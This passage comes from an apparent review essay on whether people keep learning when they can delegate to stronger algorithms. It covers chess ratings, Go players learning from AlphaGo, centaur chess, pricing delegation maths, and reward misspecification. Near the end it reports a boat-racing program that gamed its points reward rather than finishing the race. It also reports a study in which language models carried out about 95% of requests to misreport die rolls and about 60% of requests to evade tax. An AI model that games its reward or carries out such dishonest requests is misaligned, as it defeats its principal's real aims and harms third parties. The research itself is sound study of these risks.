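where $S$ is the score in that game, $E$ is the expected score from the Elo formula, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment. Since $E$ depends only on the difference between the two ratings, players who both improve by 100 points' worth of skill still score what the formula expects, and neither rating tends to move.

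Extra draws don't change ratings either, provided they replace wins and losses equally. Players rated 2000 drew about 30% of their games against each other before the pandemic and 35% after it. They still averaged half a point a game, so the extra draws didn't raise or lower their ratings overall.

Weaker players seem to have improved somewhat more than stronger ones. When two players' ratings average 2000, the one rated 200 points higher used to score 0.70 a game and now scores about 0.67. But Ben-Moshe and Genesove calculate that changes of this size are worth only 10 to 30 rating points, much less than the 144-point improvement for a player rated 2000. Players also kept roughly the same places in the rankings as they would have in normal times, whereas if only a few had improved, those few should have overtaken the rest.

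Ben-Moshe and Genesove's possible explanation is the release in September 2020 of Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network. It was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor on engine rating scales. Players had sometimes doubted earlier versions' evaluations of slow, strategic positions. According to Ben-Moshe and Genesove, the new version removed nearly all of that doubt, so players could spend their preparation working out why a recommended move was good instead of whether it was.

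This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because they contain results and not moves, and nobody recorded which players used an engine or how. Stockfish 12 was also released during the pandemic, which changed chess in other ways. The draw rate didn't drift back down, as it should have if players had merely been cautious after a long break. Ben-Moshe and Genesove also found no rule change that would explain the increase. But they can't exclude a lasting change in how readily players take risks or agree to draws, or an effect of the online chess people played during the lockdowns.

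If people improved because they practised more online, the only mistake would be to credit Stockfish. If they became more willing to agree to a draw, they may not have improved. The formula's close fit doesn't settle which happened, since a greater willingness to draw would also reduce both sides' wins. The draw rate shows no sign of a decline in skill, but evidence of an improvement would be more convincing if it came from the moves themselves.

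### Better moves in professional Go

Go almost never ends in a draw, so researchers have had to judge the moves. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) opens with Lee Sedol's first reaction to AlphaGo, that he "must study Go more", and examines whether professionals' decisions improved after his defeat.

They took 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 and graded them with KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional played. The score for a decision, in percentage points, is

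$$100 - (w_{\text{program}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the decision scores 97. Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that people learn from programs mainly in that phase.

Between 1950 and 2016, the quality of professional Go players' decisions changed very little. It rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. The analysis compares players with themselves over time, so an influx of better players can't account for the rise.

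Professionals also became more original. Every game has a first move that makes it different from all earlier games in the database. This move tends to come later as the database grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. These novel moves also improved relative to other moves. They used to score 0.61 points lower, after adjusting for who was playing and how far the game had progressed, but the gap shrank to 0.09 points after the programs arrived.

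Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the rest had improved as well. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although about 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21, so players can't have memorised the exact position. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. Finally, when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's arrival, human play after AlphaGo still looked more original.

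These tests make it unlikely that the whole improvement is rote copying, but they are less effective at detecting looser kinds of memory. For example, a professional may remember from another program that a certain type of move works well in a certain kind of corner. If KataGo ranks that move second, the tests would count it as the player's own. Recognising where a remembered idea applies, with no program to consult, still takes skill, so this limitation matters less for whether people stop learning.

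### Which professionals gained most

Choi and colleagues focus on the years around February 2017, when an update to the Go program Leela first gave the public access to a program better than the best humans. DeepMind had published a description of AlphaGo but had not released the program. They used Leela's successor, Leela Zero, to grade 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019, mainly the first thirty moves of each game.

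Before the release, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Professionals are not allowed to use programs during matches, so the improvement was in their unaided play. Serious errors, which Choi and colleagues define as moves that cut the chance of winning by ten points or more, became about a third less frequent.

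Players under 27 improved more than older players. Their gap closed by 0.20 to 0.27 points more, though the two groups had followed similar trends before the release. This helped them win more of their games against older players, up from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. With adjustments for other differences, their chance of winning rose by only 2.4 percentage points.

Professionals at every level improved, and the weaker ones caught up slightly with the stronger ones. The strongest tenth closed as much as 45% of the gap between their play and the program's, and the weakest fifth closed as much as 49%. Younger professionals pulled ahead of older ones.

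Any professional could use the new programs, and Choi and colleagues had no record of who did, so they had no control group and relied on indirect comparisons. Players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was high, improved more than players in Japan, where interest was much lower. Players did not visibly improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an earlier program that was far weaker than professionals. These comparisons, along with the increase in moves that exactly matched the program's first choice, are good evidence that players learned from programs that were better than they were.

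The younger players' advantage was largest in the opening and shrank as Choi and colleagues included later moves. They suggest that players have most to learn in the opening because the possibilities are hardest to assess when the board is nearly empty. But openings are also the easiest part of a game to prepare and remember, so the gains there probably come from both better judgement and better preparation.

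The record of professional Go refutes the broad claim that people will stop learning anything a machine does better, but it isn't evidence against Huang and Vishnoi's model, because the professionals can't delegate during a match.

### What happens when players may use engines

Some chess tournaments do allow engines, and they suggest what chess would be like without the ban. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, they played unaided. In centaur chess, they could consult an engine at any point. In engine chess, they chose an engine and adjusted its settings, and the engine played by itself.

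Ordinary chess skill had almost no effect on results in centaur games, where players could consult an engine. An extra 100 rating points multiplied a player's odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 in conventional games but only about 1.01 in centaur games, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A higher rating still made defeat very slightly less likely in centaur games. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

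A different skill took its place. Players who had done well in earlier centaur games tended to do well in later ones, and this ability was unrelated to their chess ratings. It may consist of choosing and tuning engines, or finding settings that exploit an opponent's engine, but Krakowski and colleagues found no clear account of how the best players did it. In engine games, the players who were better at handling engines may have been worse at ordinary chess, although that result is based on only 84 games and could be due to chance.

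The samples are small, with 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. The engine sample is too small to support firm conclusions, even though a further statistical test by Krakowski and colleagues favoured no effect of chess skill in those games. The centaur result is more reliable because the same players' ratings predicted their results in conventional chess so well. Most of them were ordinary tournament players, with an average rating of about 1800, so a world champion might have contributed more. But engines have improved much since 2017, which probably leaves a human partner even less to add.

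This is the best evidence from chess for the view that people will stop learning. If all tournaments allowed engines, someone who wanted to win would have little reason to study chess and good reason to study engines. She might still learn the game for pleasure, but learning it would no longer earn her prizes or standing. The argument that contests preserve the skill therefore depends on a rule against using engines, and most workplaces, including the pricing manager's, have no such rule.

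### What a few forbidden moves are worth

The ban also has to work. A player who copies every move from an engine is fairly easy to catch, because detection methods look for many excellent moves that are hard for a human to find. A player who copies only one or two moves is much harder to identify. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, estimated how much such a player could gain.

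The estimate comes from simulated games between two copies of Stockfish weakened to a rating of 1500. In some games, the copy playing White received one or two moves from a version rated 3190. Without help, White scored an average of 0.515 points a game, slightly more than half because White moves first. One move of help at a well-chosen moment raised the score to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822. By the Elo formula, these gains are equivalent to roughly 140 and 255 rating points. A single move of help at a random moment brought no gain, so nearly all the benefit depended on timing.

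Keren's simulation used weakened engines in place of human players, and he has not yet tested the result on people. A club player might not see how to follow up a brilliant move from the engine, or might ask for help at the wrong time. The gain could also be quite different in games between grandmasters, who make fewer large mistakes for an engine to correct. Still, the simulation suggests that a cheat needs very little help to outscore an equally skilled opponent.

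In a playing hall, organisers can search the players and keep phones outside, though this doesn't always work. FIDE, the international chess federation, banned the grandmaster Igor Rausis for six years in a high-profile cheating case. Online, a player may have an engine open in another window. Keren reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, including those of a few grandmasters. That is a tiny share of 250 million registrations but a larger share of the people who play. Honest players may tolerate an occasional cheat, but if they came to suspect most of their opponents, a high online rating would earn little respect and they would have less reason to work for one.

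## The view that one should delegate whenever the algorithm performs better

Unlike a chess player at a tournament, a firm that sets prices is free to let a program decide, and its only goal is a profitable result. People who favour delegation conclude that the firm should use the program's prices if they earn more, and that a manager who insists on deciding for herself is sacrificing her employer's profit for her own satisfaction. In medicine, refusing to use the better algorithm could harm the patient.

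People also routinely delegate to agents who are far from ideal. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of financial advisers, who charge fees that clients would rather not pay, and doctors, who spend less time on each case than patients would like. People still rely on them because their competence makes up for these drawbacks. On this view, people should weigh an algorithm's benefits against its drawbacks in the same way.

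### How often the algorithm can afford to fail

Suppose that a pricing manager earns her firm 50 per decision. A program earns 70 when it works, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it fails and loses 300, for instance by selling a television far below cost. Checking its work costs 3 per decision, and $\varepsilon$ counts only the failures that get past the check. Delegating then earns an average of

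$$70(1-\varepsilon) - 300\varepsilon - 3 = 67 - 370\varepsilon$$

This is more than 50 if $\varepsilon$ is below 17/370, or about 4.6%. If the manager loses skill by delegating and the firm prices that loss at 7 per decision, the limit falls to 10/370, or about 2.7%.

A program that fails 5% of the time does better than the manager in 95 of every 100 decisions, but it earns only 48.5 on average, so the firm should keep the manager. If a failure costs 3,000 instead of 300, the highest acceptable failure rate is about 0.55%, and even a program that does better 99 times out of 100 is a bad choice. A firm that would go bankrupt after one such loss would have to be even more cautious, because it might not stay in business long enough to earn the average.

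Rare failures are also easy to miss in a trial. A program that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of making 20 decisions without a failure, and the firm would then believe that every decision earns 70. To be 95% confident that $\varepsilon$ is below 4.6%, the firm would need to see about 64 decisions in a row without a failure, and for the 0.55% limit it would need about 540. Even these figures are correct only if failures are independent, and a program that responds wrongly to a change in the market may misprice hundreds of products on the same day.

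### What the algorithm has to be better than

A manager who delegates every decision needs more than a program with a better average. Herrmann and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dorst and colleagues, consider a principal and an algorithm with the same aims but different beliefs. The principal can expect to do at least as well by delegating every possible decision only if she *totally trusts* the algorithm:

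$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\right] \ge t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's expectation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the algorithm's. If she learns that the program's expectation of what a price will earn is at least 70, her own must be at least 70 too. The same must hold for every other quantity $X$ and threshold $t$. A program that is usually right but overconfident about new products fails this condition. The manager could still delegate the pricing of established products. That only requires her to expect the program to do better on the decisions it is likely to face. Herrmann and colleagues show that such limited delegation can be worthwhile even if the program's aims differ somewhat from hers.

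An algorithm that beats the unaided principal may still do worse than a principal who takes its advice. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an overly cautious forecaster that gives a 60% chance of rain on days when rain is certain and a 40% chance on days when it never rains. Suppose a bet costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Someone who knows only that it rains on half of all days gains by letting the forecaster bet for her, because it bets on exactly the right days. But if the bet costs 90 cents, the forecaster refuses it even when rain is certain. A person who heard the forecast and knew how cautious it was would bet on those days and make 10 cents each time.

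So the case for delegating depends partly on how well people use advice, and they often use it badly.

### An experiment with an advisor, a coach and a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares advice with delegation in a three-player bargaining game. Each player starts with chips of several colours and knows what each colour is worth to her, but not what it is worth to the others. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, the players keep whatever value they have gained. The game is general-sum because a trade can benefit both sides if each values the chips she receives more than those she gives up.

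The 243 participants, in 81 groups, each played three games, with a different kind of help in each. The *advisor* suggested an offer or a response, which the player could change. The *coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. The *delegate* chose and acted by itself, and the player could not veto its choice. All three ran on the same language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, so in the delegate games they could delegate fully on some turns and not on others. The other players couldn't see whether they had used the help.

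Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Groups without AI had reached 0.537 in an earlier experiment, and simulated groups of only AI agents reached 0.595. The table shows how the three kinds of help changed the group's share, the two traders' average combined gain per accepted offer, and which kind of help participants said they would choose if they played again.

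| Help available | Change in group's share | Joint gain, offers made with AI | Joint gain, offers made without AI | Participants preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 19% |

The other 21% wanted no help. More than twice as many people chose the advisor as chose the delegate, although only the delegate seems to have raised the group's gains noticeably.

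The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, however. If the delegate had no effect, a difference as large as 0.084 would arise by chance about 3% of the time. After correcting for having tested three kinds of help, Zhu and colleagues put the figure at 10%, above the usual 5% threshold. The other gains they report, 0.028 per person and 0.043 after allowing for people who never used the delegate to make an offer, add no independent support, because the first is 0.084 divided among three players and the second is 0.028 divided by the 65% who did use it. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment, although recruitment and pay were the same. A gain of 0.084 would put the delegate groups at about 0.62, above the groups made up entirely of AI agents, which suggests that the estimate may be somewhat too high.

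### Whether people spoil good advice

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. People like cautious trades that look fair, such as one chip for one chip, and tend to pull the AI's suggestions in that direction. When players asked the advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed their offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, players who consulted the coach kept their first answer 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

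The table gives some reason to doubt that this filter explains the result. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help were worth almost as much as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29) and were nearly as numerous (158 against 160). Most of the difference between the two kinds of game came from the offers people made by themselves, which were worth 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. Editing the AI's suggestions can't directly explain this difference.

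Players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained 0.218 in delegate games, about 22% more than the 0.179 of an average player in a group without AI, and more than the 0.201 of those who did use it. The delegate's offers may have improved trading for everybody. If so, the delegate did not exploit people who bargained for themselves, and a player could do well by letting others delegate. But advisor games contained about as many good AI offers, and players who went without help in those games gained nothing extra. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspect that the better bargainers chose to play unaided in delegate games, which would make the benefit to non-users look larger than it was. The 22% gain is also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

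Time pressure may also have contributed. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Players using the advisor or the coach had to read the response and act on it in the time left, whereas the delegate acted immediately. A manager with an afternoon to consider a recommendation might use it better than these players did.

### Why people preferred the advisor

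Many people who chose the advisor said it was effective, and many also liked keeping control. Some who wanted no help didn't trust AI. People who chose the delegate often said it made the game easier. Zhu and colleagues think the best explanation is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on algorithms. People tend to be less reluctant when they can modify the algorithm's output.

The participants also had little reason to think that the delegate was good, because the instructions deliberately left out that the AI bargained better than people. Those who trusted AI more before the game used it more. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people also delegated more in other tasks, including grammar and travel questions, when they were more confident in the AI's accuracy. Since no one in the bargaining game knew the AI's record, the experiment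 can't show how many would still have refused the delegate if they had.

Choosing the advisor may also have been sensible. The delegate's estimated benefit to each player was about a sixth of what people gained without AI, or less than a dollar on a bonus that averaged $4.50. Someone who enjoys bargaining could reasonably give that up to make her own decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want AI to do for them in everyday life and at work, found that they consider the value of taking part in an activity as well as trust and financial benefit.

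This defence is weaker for the pricing manager, because her employer pays for the control she enjoys. She has a better reason for caution if she will be blamed for the program's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues point out that in a real organisation it can be unclear whether the person who delegated, the algorithm or its developers should answer for a loss. They suggest delegation with override, in which the program acts unless the user vetoes its choice within a set time, but they haven't tested this. They also warn that the benefit shrinks if users feel they must check everything. In the pricing example, even a program that never fails earns only 20 more per decision than the manager, so checks that cost more than that would wipe out the gain.

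### Carrying out a plan without slips

Delegation may also help people whose plans are as good as the algorithm's, because they can get tired, distracted or angry while carrying them out. In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) ask whether it is better to choose a delegate that may be wrong or to play for oneself and sometimes make mistakes.

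In their model, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds they pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, they keep what they have left, and otherwise there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. If all six pay 2 in every round, they reach exactly 120, so one missed payment leaves them short unless somebody makes up for it.

Each player intends to follow one of five rules. Three are to pay 0, 2 or 4 in every round. The other two pay 2 in the first round and then respond to what the others paid in the previous round, one by matching it and the other by paying more when they paid less. A person who plays for herself has a probability $\varepsilon$ of paying the wrong amount in any round. A person who chooses a ready-made delegate has the same probability of choosing the wrong one, and a person who programs a delegate has that probability of getting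 each of its four settings wrong. In both cases, the delegate then follows its rule without error.

Terrucha and colleagues simulate a population in which players tend to copy whoever earns more. Groups that choose ready-made delegates reach the target more often than groups that play for themselves as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.45. For groups that program their delegates, the limit is about 0.16, mainly because even rare slips during play help the selfish rule of always paying nothing spread quickly. If players can choose whether to delegate, the population favours ready-made delegates up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.38 and programmed ones up to about 0.09.

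Much of this advantage comes from how the model counts mistakes. If the chance of error in each decision, $\varepsilon$, is 0.1, a person who plays ten rounds has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake. A person who sets four parameters has a 34% chance of getting at least one wrong, and a person who chooses a delegate has a 10% chance of choosing badly. A bad choice can also be harmless. Someone who wants to pay 2 every time but mistakenly picks the delegate that matches the others will still pay 2 as long as the others do.

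Terrucha and colleagues use the same $\varepsilon$ throughout because no experiment has shown how the error rates differ, and they call the model a proof of concept. Choosing a delegate that does what one wants may be much harder than paying 2 when one intends to. The model also doesn't let players make up for their own slips in later rounds, or correct a delegate once the game has begun. Its delegates are simple fixed rules, but a language model given the same situation twice may act differently, so one can't assume it will carry out a plan perfectly.

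The argument has some experimental support. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played a similar game, and the groups that delegated succeeded more often. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers this research, describes delegation as a commitment that stops people from changing course during the game and limits emotional reactions to what others do. This helps when the original plan was good, but it also prevents people from acting on what they have since learned. Participants in the experiment said they would rather delegate again if they could program their own agents, whereas the model predicts more delegation when the agents are ready-made.

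### When the best move is bad advice

An algorithm that makes better decisions than a person doesn't always give her the best advice, because she has to make the later decisions herself. Suppose a chess engine finds a move that wins by force, but only if the player follows it with five difficult moves in a row. If she has a 70% chance of finding each of them and loses if she misses one, she will win about 17% of the time. A simpler move that gives her a 60% chance of winning would be better advice, even though the engine ranks it lower.

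Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, express this with two versions of the value function. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected result of playing move $a$ in position $s$ and then playing perfectly, and $Q^H(s,a)$ the expected result of playing the same move and then continuing as a person of the player's strength would. The two kinds of advice are

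$$a_{\text{engine}} = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a), \qquad a_{\text{person}} = \arg\max_a Q^H(s,a)$$

If the player gets help only once in a game, the move with the highest $Q^H$ is the best advice by definition, since she will play every later move herself. But $Q^H$ is hard to estimate. Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to predict what players of a given rating would do and how their games would end.

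They first tested the advice on simulated players, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. At every rating, players won more often after a single piece of value-aware advice, which maximises $Q^H$, than after Stockfish's choice. The difference was just over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400, who are better at following up Stockfish's moves.

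The result changed when players got help more often. For players rated 800, value-aware advice remained better when it replaced up to half of their moves, but for players rated 2400 it was better only up to about 5%. Beyond that, Stockfish's moves won more often. A move that demands precise play is a good choice if a strong engine will also supply most of the later moves.

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games against the network. Each game began just after a move chosen by Stockfish, by the value-aware method, or by the network's imitation of a human player. Among players rated below 2000, the value-aware moves led to significantly more wins than either alternative. The difference exceeded 35 percentage points at the lowest ratings, but the value-aware moves and Stockfish's did equally well at the highest.

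These large differences don't apply to ordinary positions. To detect an effect with so few games, Narayanan and colleagues used only positions where their network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the value-aware move. The prediction was too low for the weakest players and wrong for the strongest, so the network seems to predict human play less accurately than the simulations assume. The players also couldn't reject the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board.

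An algorithm does not need to adapt its advice to people who either follow all of it or ignore all of it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that the algorithm should then recommend its own best policy, however likely the person is to follow it. The person's result is an average of what the algorithm would achieve and what the person would achieve alone, and the advice affects only the algorithm's part.

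When people follow only some of the advice they receive, as the players in the bargaining game did, the advice needs to account for the decisions they make themselves. The players' advisor ran on the same underlying agent as the delegate, and Zhu and colleagues did not test an advisor that allowed for how people would play their later turns. Such an advisor might have done better, so the experiment compares delegation with only one kind of advice. A firm in the same position can let the program make the whole series of pricing decisions, or have it recommend prices that still work well when the manager makes the next few decisions herself.

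## The view that an algorithm must first pursue its principal's aims

An algorithm's better performance is a reason to delegate only if it performs better at what the principal wants. An Elo rating measures how often a program wins, and a trial of a pricing program measures its success at whatever reward the firm chose. Proponents of this view argue that a principal has to check that the reward matches her aims before she counts the program's strength as a reason to delegate. If the reward leaves out part of what she wants, a stronger program can serve her worse than a weaker one, because it is better at gaining reward at the expense of what was left out.

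### Winning at Go and winning by a lot

Go is a good test case because a programmer can reward a program either for winning or for the number of points it wins by. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo only for winning.

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's number one, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017). The score alone doesn't prove that AlphaGo gave up points, because the game may have been close, as Hassabis called it in DeepMind's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017). *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence by identifying specific endgame moves by AlphaGo that were worse than other available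 moves.

Suppose a program has to choose between a safe move and a bold one. The reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Move | Wins | Losses | Average reward | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99% of games, by 0.5 points | 1% of games, by 0.5 points | 0.98 | 0.49 points |
| Bold | 90% of games, by 20.5 points | 10% of games, by 10.5 points | 0.80 | 17.4 points |

A program trained to win chooses the safe move, which is right for a principal who gets a prize for winning. But if she instead receives $100 for every point she wins by and pays $100 for every point she loses by, the safe move earns her $49 on average and the bold move earns her $1,740. A stronger program wouldn't help her, since it would only find the safe move more reliably.

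The problem is worst when the program is far ahead. Morandin and colleagues describe the chance of winning as

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta d}}$$

where $d$ is the predicted lead in points and $\beta$ is higher when that prediction is more certain. With $\beta = 1$, a move that reduces the lead from one point to zero lowers the chance of winning from 73% to 50%. A move that reduces it from 20 points to 10 lowers the chance by less than 0.005 percentage points. The reward then gives the program almost no reason to avoid wasting ten points.

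### Why rewarding the margin can backfire

If the program were rewarded for points, which is the obvious solution, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point, as *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) warns. In the example, the program would then choose the bold move and lose ten games in a hundred instead of one, which is wrong for the principal who wants the prize.

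Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a version of Leela Zero to predict and maximise the score on a 9×9 Go board. They stopped after 1.4 million games of self-play, when it was no longer improving. It was weaker than a comparable program trained on wins, and it lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur, although it was clearly ahead in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly played for a larger margin instead of a narrow win, and lost as a result.

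This single training run shows that a reward closer to the principal's aim can produce a worse agent, though it doesn't show that rewarding the score must fail. Even a principal paid by the margin would have little use for a program that overreaches and loses.

Other programs have done better by keeping winning as the main target. Morandin and colleagues trained their program on wins, but it also learned how the chance of winning would change if either side received extra points. When it is far ahead, it can evaluate moves as though it had given up part of its lead, so that each point matters again. The program beat a professional on the small board.

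KataGo, which Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, developed, adds a limited bonus for points to the 1 or −1 for the result:

$$u_{\text{score}} = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the final margin, $x_0$ is the program's current estimate of that margin, and $b$ is the width of the board. Wu set $c$ to 0.4 for most of the training, so the bonus never exceeds 0.4, while winning rather than losing adds 2. On a full board of 19 lines, with an estimated margin of 10 points, the bold move in the example is worth 0.89 and the safe move 0.86. If the bold move won only 85% of games, its value would fall to 0.78 and the program would choose the safe one.

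Wu added this bonus partly to make KataGo more useful to people who analyse their games with it. Someone with other priorities would need a different $c$. To set it, she would have to know how much of her chance of winning to give up for ten more points, and she may never have thought about that.

### Contracts and the terms nobody writes down

In Go, the missing aim is at least a number that appears at the end of every game. Most aims are harder to specify, and economists have long studied this difficulty in contracts between people. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that a reward function is incomplete for much the same reasons as a contract.

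A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Nobody can foresee them all, and drafting terms for even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Courts also can't verify some of the things that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

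Designers of reward functions face the same limits. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The program learned to score highly by circling around a few targets, and it never finished the race.

People can work with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps themselves. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day somebody leaves a vase in her path. The contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase anyway. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call unwritten obligations like this one implied terms. Law and shared norms supply them, and both sides rely on them when they make the agreement.

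A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the penalty would be wrong if the boxes held equipment that injured patients urgently needed. It might be right again if the patients considered the vase sacred. Covering all such cases would require a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that an aligned system must be able to work out which norms apply, as a human worker does, instead of relying on a fixed set.

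Economic research on contracts also suggests that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can damage the rest of it. Teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, and mechanics paid for completed repairs may recommend repairs that customers don't need. In both cases a weaker incentive may work better. A pricing program rewarded for each day's profit could similarly overcharge regular customers, who keep buying for a while and then leave.

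Another option is to reward the agent for the final outcome, which economists compare to selling the agent the firm. A firm could reward a pricing program for profit over several years. This measure includes the cost of losing customers, but each result would take years to arrive, and reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience.

### What people lose when they program a delegate

A principal who writes the decision rule herself doesn't have to worry about what an algorithm learned from its reward, but she can still fail to get what she wants. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025) found this in an experiment with 460 people.

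The participants played the common-fund game over ten rounds in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if they missed it. In some groups people played for themselves, and in others they programmed a delegate.

A participant programmed a delegate by choosing its first payment and its response to each possible average payment by the others in the previous round. She also chose how large the fund had to be for the delegate to switch to a second set of responses, so she could tell it to stop paying once the group reached the target. She could not change the program during the game.

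Where players could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in a round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the groups that delegated. The delegating groups' funds averaged close to 80, so they were not trying to keep their money. But the totals varied widely, and a group that collects 78 still misses the target. People who played for themselves could see how much was missing and adjust their payments in the remaining rounds.

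When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, the groups that delegated contributed 92 on average, more than they needed and more than the groups that played for themselves. Delegation did not significantly change how often these groups reached the target.

Terrucha and colleagues then ran an unannounced second game with the same groups and let people reprogram their delegates. Reprogramming helped people aim for the target. Those whose group had failed raised their contributions, and in the version with three possible payments the average fund fell from 92 to 80. But groups still did not hit the target consistently. Their funds varied widely, and in the version with five possible payments the delegating groups again did worse than the others.

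This result qualifies the earlier finding by Fernández Domingos and colleagues that groups that delegated succeeded more often. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the contrast may be due to the earlier experiment's groups of six and 90% risk of losing everything. The result also exposes a weakness in Terrucha and colleagues' own simulation, which found an advantage for delegates but didn't let human players make up for earlier slips. This matters because carrying out instructions without error is of limited use when the instructions need correcting along the way.

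### Rules, examples and goals

Language models can follow much vaguer instructions than these delegates. Because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, they also have far more information about vases and rotten peas than the robot in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example. But an agent that can recognise a norm may still break it if its principal prefers that. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined both what people ask of machines and what the machines then do.

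Participants rolled a die ten times in private and received one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing a rule that stated what to report for each roll, choosing a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

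About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with goals. The pattern was nearly the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues think that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating. To cheat with a rule, someone has to write that the machine should report a 6 when she rolls a 1, whereas with the dial she only has to ask for profit. Some people may also have taken the dial to mean that profit was an acceptable aim. Köbis and colleagues got similar results after renaming its two ends, but profit was still one of the options.

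In further experiments, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for a language model. In the die-rolling task, participants asked for some dishonesty in about a quarter of the instructions, about equally often for people and language models. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked language models to declare slightly less of their income (83%) than they asked people to (85%).

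The agents' behaviour differed much more than the instructions did. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they lost money by refusing. On average, the four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-rolling task and about 60% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models complied less often with requests to evade tax because the norms against tax evasion are well known.

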